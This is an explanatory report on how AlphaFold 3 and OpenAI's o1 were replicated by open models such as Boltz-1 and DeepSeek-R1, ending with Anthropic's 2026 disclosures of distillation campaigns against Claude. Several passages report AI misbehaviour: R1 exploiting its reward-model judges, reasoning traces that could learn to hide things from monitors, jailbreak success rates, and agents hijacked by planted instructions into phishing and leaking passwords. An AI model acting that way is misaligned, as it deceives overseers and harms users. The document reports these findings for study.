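A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, could predict the shape of most proteins from their sequences. DeepMind published its code, and other scientists soon adapted it to predict how proteins bind to each other. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules (including many drugs) fit together.

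*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program predicts a structure. The user enters the sequences and chemical formulas of the molecules. The program looks up related proteins, because parts that have changed together during evolution probably touch. A large network then builds a table describing every pair of parts. A second network, a diffusion model like those behind many image generators, starts with randomly scattered atoms and gradually moves them into a plausible structure. The program normally produces 25 structures and keeps the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

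To test a prediction for a small molecule, researchers measure how far each atom is from its position in an experiment and combine the distances d₁ to dₙ:

r.m.s.d. = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

A prediction usually passes if the result is below 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Errors of 1, 1 and 3 ångströms give 1.9, which narrowly passes. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*, reports that AlphaFold 3 got 76% of such cases right in the companies' own tests, against 52% for the best earlier software.

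### What DeepMind withheld, and why

*Nature* published the paper with pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms in detail but cannot be run on a computer. Scientists could use the model only through a free website, which was limited to non-commercial work and, at first, to ten predictions a day. The website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists could not try out new drug candidates.

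DeepMind gave a commercial reason for restricting access. Its head of AI for science, Pushmeet Kohli, told a *Nature* reporter that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, quotes the interview and adds that DeepMind never named biosecurity as a reason.

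*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that biosecurity is one of the factors the journal considers when deciding whether a paper must come with code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, 2024). *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) says that DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that it could release the model safely, with no material increase in risk over similar tools already available. The website still blocked a small number of viral proteins, but mainly to test screening methods for more powerful models later.

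"Release" in that document meant the website, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind thought the weights were safe to publish. Still, the limits on drug-like molecules fit the commercial explanation better, and DeepMind gave academics the weights six months later.

### The open letter

Within a week, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, complained to *Nature* in a letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that nobody could check the paper's claims on a large scale, or test its central claim about new drug-like molecules at all. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The scientists expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months and waste money. By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter, including employees of Moderna, Genentech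 and GSK.

*Nature* replied in an editorial that most research worldwide is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* quotes several scientists who saw a double standard, because *Nature* expects academics to supply their code. The editorial makes a fair case for publishing the paper but a weaker defence of the review, because *Nature* could have insisted that Dunbrack see the code in confidence.

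DeepMind gave way quickly. By 16 May, when the letter had about 650 signatures, the company had promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Nobody had rebuilt the model yet, so the protest probably influenced the decision more than competition did.

DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular graphics program that both were for non-commercial use only, and that getting the weights meant filling in a form and waiting two or three days for approval. *Nature* added an *Addendum* to the paper with a link to the code. DeepMind released the code for running the model but not the code for training it.

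### The replications

By then Baidu, ByteDance and a San Francisco start-up had released their own versions, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed within days.

| Model | Builder | First release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later open to businesses |
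| Protenix | ByteDance | Autumn 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later open to businesses |
| Boltz-1 | MIT, with staff from two drug companies | November 2024 | Open to businesses |
| Boltz-2 | The MIT group and partners | June 2025 | Open to businesses |
| OpenFold3 | The OpenFold consortium | October 2025 (preview) | Open to businesses |

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltz-1 as the first model of AlphaFold 3's quality that was fully open to commercial users. The team published the weights, training code and data under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the software. OpenFold3 took the longest of the replications, although Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had started work within weeks of the AlphaFold 3 paper.

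In the best comparison, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Basel collected 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all published after the models' training data ended. They ran AlphaFold 3 and three of the copies on them, but not HelixFold3 or OpenFold3. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better overall at placing the small molecule, but it wasn't the best on every structure.

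The models also had similar scores on a simpler task, predicting the shape of the pocket where the molecule binds. The last column includes only one structure from each group of similar ones, so that heavily studied proteins don't dominate the score.

| Model | Accurate pocket, all structures | Accurate pocket, one per group |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | 87% |
| Protenix | 91% | 83% |
| Boltz-1 | 91% | 83% |
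| Chai-1 | 90% | 82% |

AlphaFold 3 has a clearer lead on antibodies, the immune proteins behind many modern drugs. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* found it generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. Still, the copies are close enough that the choice of test can change which model ranks first, and reports on Boltz-2 conflict. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that Boltz-2 beats AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies, while *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2 as slightly less accurate.

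The copies also share the original's main weakness. All four models in the Basel test placed molecules accurately when their training data included a similar molecule in a similar pocket, and much less accurately when it didn't. They usually found the right pocket but had trouble placing an unfamiliar molecule inside it. Boltz-2 didn't seem to generalise any better, although its training data covered nearly two more years.

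### Why a description was enough

Unlike Vicuna, the AlphaFold 3 copies matched most of the original's measured ability, because their builders could repeat nearly everything DeepMind had done.

The paper was unusually detailed, with a supplement that gave the training settings and pseudocode for each part of the model. Wohlwend and colleagues could follow the pseudocode closely enough to question individual lines, and they changed the order of operations in one place because they thought the published order would make training harder.

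The training data were public too. AlphaFold 3 learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of about 200,000 structures deposited by scientists around the world. The builders of Boltz-1 used the same archive with the same cut-off date. They added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an open rebuild of AlphaFold 2, so their replication included some distillation. DeepMind had done something similar, training AlphaFold 3 on an earlier AlphaFold model's predictions to keep it from predicting false structure in floppy parts of proteins.

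Computing was the remaining obstacle, and a university group could overcome it. Boltz-1 trained for 68,000 steps with 128 examples in each:

68,000 × 128 ≈ 8.7 million examples

AlphaFold 3 trained for nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples in each, or about 38 million examples in total. Wohlwend and colleagues estimated that this took roughly four times as much computing time as training their own model, Boltz-1. They still found full-sized training runs expensive, so they tested most of their changes on a smaller model first. Even so, Boltz-1 had 13 authors and did not need a company with Meta's resources, as a replica of GPT-3 had.

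### What scientists gained

The restricted website had allowed some independent checking. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University, who had signed the open letter, used it to enter an international prediction contest. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting groups of proteins, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made many more attempts. At the website's limit of ten predictions a day, a test as large as the Basel one would have taken more than eight months, and the website's fixed list of molecules would have ruled out much of it.

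Academics could run DeepMind's own weights from November 2024, so such tests did not depend on the copies. But the copies let researchers check whether a fault belonged to one model or to the whole approach. This makes Škrinjar and colleagues' finding about memorised structures more useful, because a drug company now knows that switching to another model of this type won't solve the problem. *ABCFold* (Elliott, Simpkin and Rigden, 2025) is a tool that runs AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on the same input so that biologists can compare the predictions.

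The MIT group also improved on the design. Models of this kind often produce impossible structures, with overlapping atoms or a molecule turned into its mirror image. In Wohlwend and colleagues' test, 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed physical checks, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's and 27% of Chai-1's. The group then added a correction that penalises impossible arrangements while the atoms are moving into place. With it, 97% of Boltz-1's top predictions passed, and they stayed about as accurate. Other developers can add the correction to their own diffusion models.

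*Boltz-2* also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not do. This matters for drugs because a molecule that fits but binds weakly may have no effect. The most accurate methods simulate the physics atom by atom and are too slow to use on large numbers of candidates. Boltz-2 was developed directly from the replication, and it is the best evidence that copying led to new science as well as wider access.

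Better structure predictions do not lead directly to treatments, however. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in GEN, pointed out that a predicted structure doesn't show whether a drug is toxic or would survive passage through the gut and liver.

### Drug companies and Isomorphic's next model

Drug companies could not use DeepMind's website, or the weights it later released, for commercial work. Eli Lilly and Novartis had partnerships with Isomorphic, which used AlphaFold 3 for them. Other companies had to use older tools until the open copies arrived. Some helped make those copies, and employees of Genesis Therapeutics and CHARM Therapeutics co-wrote the Boltz-1 paper. A company can also retrain an open copy on its private data, a use AlQuraishi had in mind when he began his replication.

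It is unclear how many companies chose a copy of AlphaFold 3 over a partnership with Isomorphic, or whether Isomorphic lost any business. Its partners were paying for drug design, and AlphaFold 3 was only one of the tools Isomorphic used for that.

Isomorphic published much less about its next system, IsoDDE, a drug design engine it presented in 2026. Nature's *An AlphaFold 4* reports that IsoDDE predicts how drug candidates and antibodies bind, and that the company has not disclosed how the system works. Some computational biologists worry that nobody can check the results. The replications of AlphaFold 3 may well have encouraged this secrecy by showing how quickly a detailed paper leads to competitors. But Isomorphic's commercial interests had already limited the release of AlphaFold 3 before any copy existed, and might have led to the same decision anyway.

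Secrecy should also protect IsoDDE from copying better than it protects a chatbot. Isomorphic sells drug research, so it doesn't have to let outsiders query the model, and anyone trying to copy it has no method to follow and no outputs to train on. But researchers also have less to build on than they got from the AlphaFold 3 paper.

### Biological risk

The main fear about biological models is that someone could use them to design a more dangerous virus or toxin. AlphaFold 3 only predicts the structure of molecules the user already has in mind, and the user still needs expert knowledge and a laboratory to make anything. Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report that anyone had used, or tried to use, an AI design tool to cause biological harm, but they wrote before the copies of AlphaFold 3 existed, so their statement doesn't cover how people have used those copies.

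The copies weakened two controls. Anyone running a model on their own computer avoids the website's block on viral proteins, and most copies don't require an application form. The extra risk is probably small, because approved academics got the original at about the same time and the blocked list was short. Losing these controls would matter more with a model that could design pathogens. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, has said the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without suitable protections, and that it had not reached that level. Her promise doesn't bind other developers who rebuild a model from DeepMind's papers.

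One proposal is to publish only part of the model. In 2023, DeepMind released the code for AlphaMissense, a model for studying genetic diseases, but withheld other parts to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson recommended the same for AlphaFold 3, reasoning that honest researchers could rebuild the missing parts with effort, while bad actors could not do so quickly. This would slow down an amateur, but the MIT group trained its own weights within six months without any of DeepMind's code.

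A laboratory at Princeton University is working on safeguards built into the models, including watermarks for models that predict protein structures. But anyone who trains a replica from scratch can leave the watermark out.

Checks on DNA orders don't depend on which model someone used. People generally need the matching DNA to make a designed protein or virus, and many order it from specialist companies. Members of an industry consortium have committed to screening these orders. Griffin and colleagues warn that AI could help people design sequences that current checks miss, and that benchtop machines could let them make DNA without placing an order. DeepMind and Isomorphic set out a joint biosecurity programme in July 2026. Its long-term aims include screening DNA by what it would do, even if it resembles no known threat. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* describes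 this kind of screening as an open technical problem.

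## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: hidden reasoning rebuilt in four months

The scientists who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had a detailed paper to follow. OpenAI published far less about o1, a language model it announced on 12 September 2024. It kept the weights and training recipe private. The model wrote a long reasoning trace before each answer, but OpenAI showed users only a summary. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned about as well as o1 and showed its traces in full.

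### Why OpenAI hid the traces

Earlier chatbots mostly began answering at once, while o1 could first use its trace to break a problem into steps, detect a mistake and try another approach. This greatly improved results on AIME, a mathematics exam for top American high-school students. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%.

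OpenAI hoped to read o1's reasoning traces for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. It thought this would work only if o1 could write freely, so it did not train the traces to follow its content policies. It hid the traces partly because it didn't want users to see this unfiltered text, and it also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

The safety argument is reasonable, since a model trained to write presentable traces might learn to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. But it better explains why OpenAI left the traces unfiltered than why it hid them from every customer, including researchers who would have accepted raw text. The commercial reason explains why OpenAI hid them, because a rival could train on the traces. Developers also had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought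 models*.

The announcement still gave competitors a useful hint. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and more time to think. By November, DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model online. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that on several tests the preview performed about as well as o1-preview, the early version of o1 OpenAI released in September.

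### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. It also invited people to distil R1, whereas OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' answers to build competitors. R1 was also cheap to use through DeepSeek's API. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* lists R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens and o1 at $60, about 27 times as much.

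DeepSeek first described its methods in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, which was about a month old when R1 came out.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
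| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1 outscored o1 on five of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek had an o1 score. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from official reports, because OpenAI's API is hard to reach from mainland China. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little.

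Some of the older questions, or discussions of them, might also have been in R1's training data. DeepSeek checked for this with the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training. On average R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12. R1 had therefore roughly caught up in mathematics and programming, though it did much worse on questions about obscure facts.

### Rewarding right answers

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base, without showing it any worked examples. Each round had four steps:

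1. The model received a question, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. It wrote 16 separate attempts.
3. A program checked each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. A correct attempt earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for the right layout.
4. Training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

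Nobody had to judge the reasoning itself, but this limited DeepSeek to problems whose answers a program could check, so it left out mathematical proofs.

The fourth step uses a method called group relative policy optimisation. It scores each attempt against the others on the same question. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

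Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the reward for layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores about −0.58. The same sum for other groups gives:

| Right attempts out of 16 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
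| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the mean score and the model learns nothing from that question. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model fails sometimes, but not always.

A common older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of computing power, and the predictions are unreliable for long reasoning because the first model may later retract what it has written. Comparing attempts within a group removes the need for the second model. DeepSeek also limited how much the model could change in one update and penalised it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

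Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates.

Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that the model developed on its own. That is partly right, since this training included no examples of how to check its work. But the base model had been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code from the web, so reinforcement learning may have mostly strengthened patterns it had learned there. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens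 inside the models.

### From R1-Zero to a usable chatbot

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, was hard to read and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero had produced the solutions, another DeepSeek model had tidied them up and people had checked them.
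2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model write several answers to each of a large set of problems and kept the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base on all of them.
4. It ran a shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by other models.

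DeepSeek used the judges only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the fourth stage. When it used them for more updates, the model began to exploit them, earning higher grades while getting worse at programming.

Guo and colleagues measured the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, uses another model to judge answers to general requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
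|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1 scores only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The four training stages mainly turned a model that solved problems well but was awkward to use into one people would want to use.

DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1 at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. This assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments on smaller models. It also excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on training the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls implausible. But a company without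 a base model as good as DeepSeek's could not have built R1 for $294,000.

### Teaching smaller models to reason

DeepSeek then trained six smaller open-weight models, made by Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. The models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total, nearly 30 times as much text as the largest set in "False Promise".

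Even the smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. It beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on four of five tests, losing only on a competitive programming rating. In a later study described by the Hindustan Times, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

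DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have learned as much by itself. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base from Alibaba with more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates on mathematics, programming and science. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares the two versions.

| Test | Trained directly by reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
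|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, probably because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, and a small model rarely produces good solutions to hard problems. R1's traces supply those solutions. DeepSeek had seen this difficulty earlier, when it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better.

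The two budgets in this comparison are not quite equal, because someone first had to pay to train R1. But a copier doesn't pay for the teacher's training, so the table gives it a strong reason to collect traces. The table also supports OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding them. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, though it expected that doing so would improve them considerably.

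### Sky-T1, s1 and Open-R1

Academic groups soon made small reasoning models cheaply. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1 ten days before R1. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 17,000 examples, using traces from another Alibaba model, QwQ, which showed its reasoning. Verdict reports that the training took 19 hours and cost about $450, and that Sky-T1 rivalled o1-preview.

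Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Washington released s1 less than two weeks after R1. They selected 1,000 questions, collected traces from a Google model that displayed its reasoning, and fine-tuned an Alibaba model the same size as Sky-T1 in 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or roughly $20 at the hourly price Sky-T1's builders paid. To make s1 reason for longer, their program added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, which often led it to recheck its work. With this method, s1 solved about 57% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 45% for o1-preview, but it was well behind o1-preview on graduate-level science.

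The thousand examples mainly helped Alibaba's model make better use of what it had learned in earlier training. The low prices therefore exclude nearly all of the real cost, which Alibaba and the teacher models' developers had already paid.

Hugging Face started Open-R1 within days of R1's release, to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had not published, mainly the training data and code. By May 2025 the project had released 350,000 checked reasoning traces written by R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. This model roughly matched the one of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Unlike Alpaca's builders, Hugging Face had permission to train on the original model's outputs, because R1's licence allowed distillation.

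None of these projects needed o1's hidden traces. Once other developers displayed their models' traces, anyone who wanted examples of long reasoning could get them from those models.

### OpenAI's accusation

News reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security staff had reportedly seen people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn, and believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI did not publish account records or matching text, so outsiders could not check who these people were, what they had collected or whether any of it was used to train R1.

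DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during *Nature*'s peer review, when it told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

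DeepSeek also reported that, before OpenAI announced o1, it had applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, too early for its training data to include text from o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while Alibaba's own chat version solved 7.9%. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve reasoning without any help from o1, though the experiment can't show what data went into R1.

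Two outside researchers quoted by Scientific American found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 at about the same time.

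DeepSeek is unlikely to have gotten R1's reasoning by copying o1's. OpenAI's customers could not see o1's full traces, and R1-Zero reached nearly the same AIME score as R1 without any worked examples. A narrower accusation, that DeepSeek used answers from OpenAI's models for other parts of R1's training, is harder to dismiss. R1 also learned from examples of writing, translation and factual answers, some of them reused from an earlier DeepSeek chatbot, and OpenAI's answers could have been useful there. DeepSeek's denial to the referees concerned reasoning examples, and its statement about web pages and e-books concerned the base model, so neither ruled this out.

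Nobody outside the company can settle this, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it also obtains private datasets from other firms under contract. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a published critique objecting that the undisclosed data make the *Nature* paper's work hard to reproduce. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, but that doesn't resolve the question either, because it concerns another company's models.

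### Nvidia's worst day

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, investors sold shares in companies that supply AI computing. *DeepSeek Releases an OpenAI-Comparable Large Language Model* reported that NVIDIA's share price fell nearly 14% during the day. NVIDIA closed down 17%, losing almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Meta's shares also dropped when trading opened but had more than recovered by the time of that article.

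Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a leading model so cheaply, AI companies would buy fewer chips. But reasoning models need far more computing for each answer. On 366 competition problems, R1's reasoning averaged 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o's entire answers averaged 711. Cheaper models can also increase demand for chips by attracting more users.

Big technology companies kept increasing their spending on data centres during 2025. NVIDIA's shares passed their earlier level by the summer, and in October it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors had therefore misjudged what R1 meant for chip demand, at least over that period.

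The effect on OpenAI is harder to measure. R1 offered developers a much cheaper alternative, and people had downloaded it from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss reasoning models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Competition from R1 probably encouraged the release, but OpenAI also faced other strong open models by then. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, as companies routinely do with old models.

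### Safety without the filter

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to make explosives, and that its reasoning can make those instructions more workable. They also warn that anyone with the weights could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

DeepSeek measured part of this risk with 1,120 questions about topics such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. It posed the questions first directly and then with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

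| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |

The filter first looks for suspicious words in the user's request. If it finds any, another DeepSeek model reviews the conversation and can have the answer withdrawn. The filter rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak attempts. But it runs on DeepSeek's servers, so someone who downloads R1 gets the unfiltered model in the last row. DeepSeek advises companies that offer R1 to add a similar filter, though its licence does not require one.

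A US government evaluation in autumn 2025 reached similar conclusions about jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1 called R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

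The center also tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. It planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Even a company that installs R1 for a harmless purpose could therefore lose data to an attacker.

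NIST presented the results in openly political terms. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The government had asked the center to assess "adversary" systems, so the center had a reason to stress their faults. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% still makes the jailbreak result believable, although the two tests used different questions. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from poorer safety training. Closed models such as GPT-5 can also rely on their developers' filters, so gpt-oss, another open-weight model, would be the fairest comparison for R1.

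In the same evaluation, one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

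## The distillation campaigns against Claude, 2026

In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It gave much more detail than OpenAI, which had published nothing outsiders could check when it suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI models' answers. For six of the companies, Anthropic counted the exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so none of the seven had an authorised way to buy Claude's answers.

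### Anthropic's two disclosures

Anthropic published the first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, and mainly targeted Claude's programming and agentic skills. DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thought was probably meant to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects.

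Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI complained to the US Congress the same month in a memo describing activity that suggested DeepSeek was trying to distil advanced American models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). In the memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but ruled out "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Google reported at about the same time that commercially motivated groups were sending its Gemini model thousands of prompts to clone it.

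The second disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed on 10 September with much larger numbers.

| Company (its models) | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
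| Zhipu (GLM) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that each campaign ran for its whole period. They matter because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek sent about half as many requests as Moonshot in total, but more than three times as many per day on average. The February post gave no periods, so nobody can work out how fast the copying grew between the two disclosures.

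Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and Anthropic says the answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba's staff also used Claude as an engineering assistant, for example to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September disclosure also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no count for them, because it describes how they obtained other people's conversations with Claude.

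### How a campaign works

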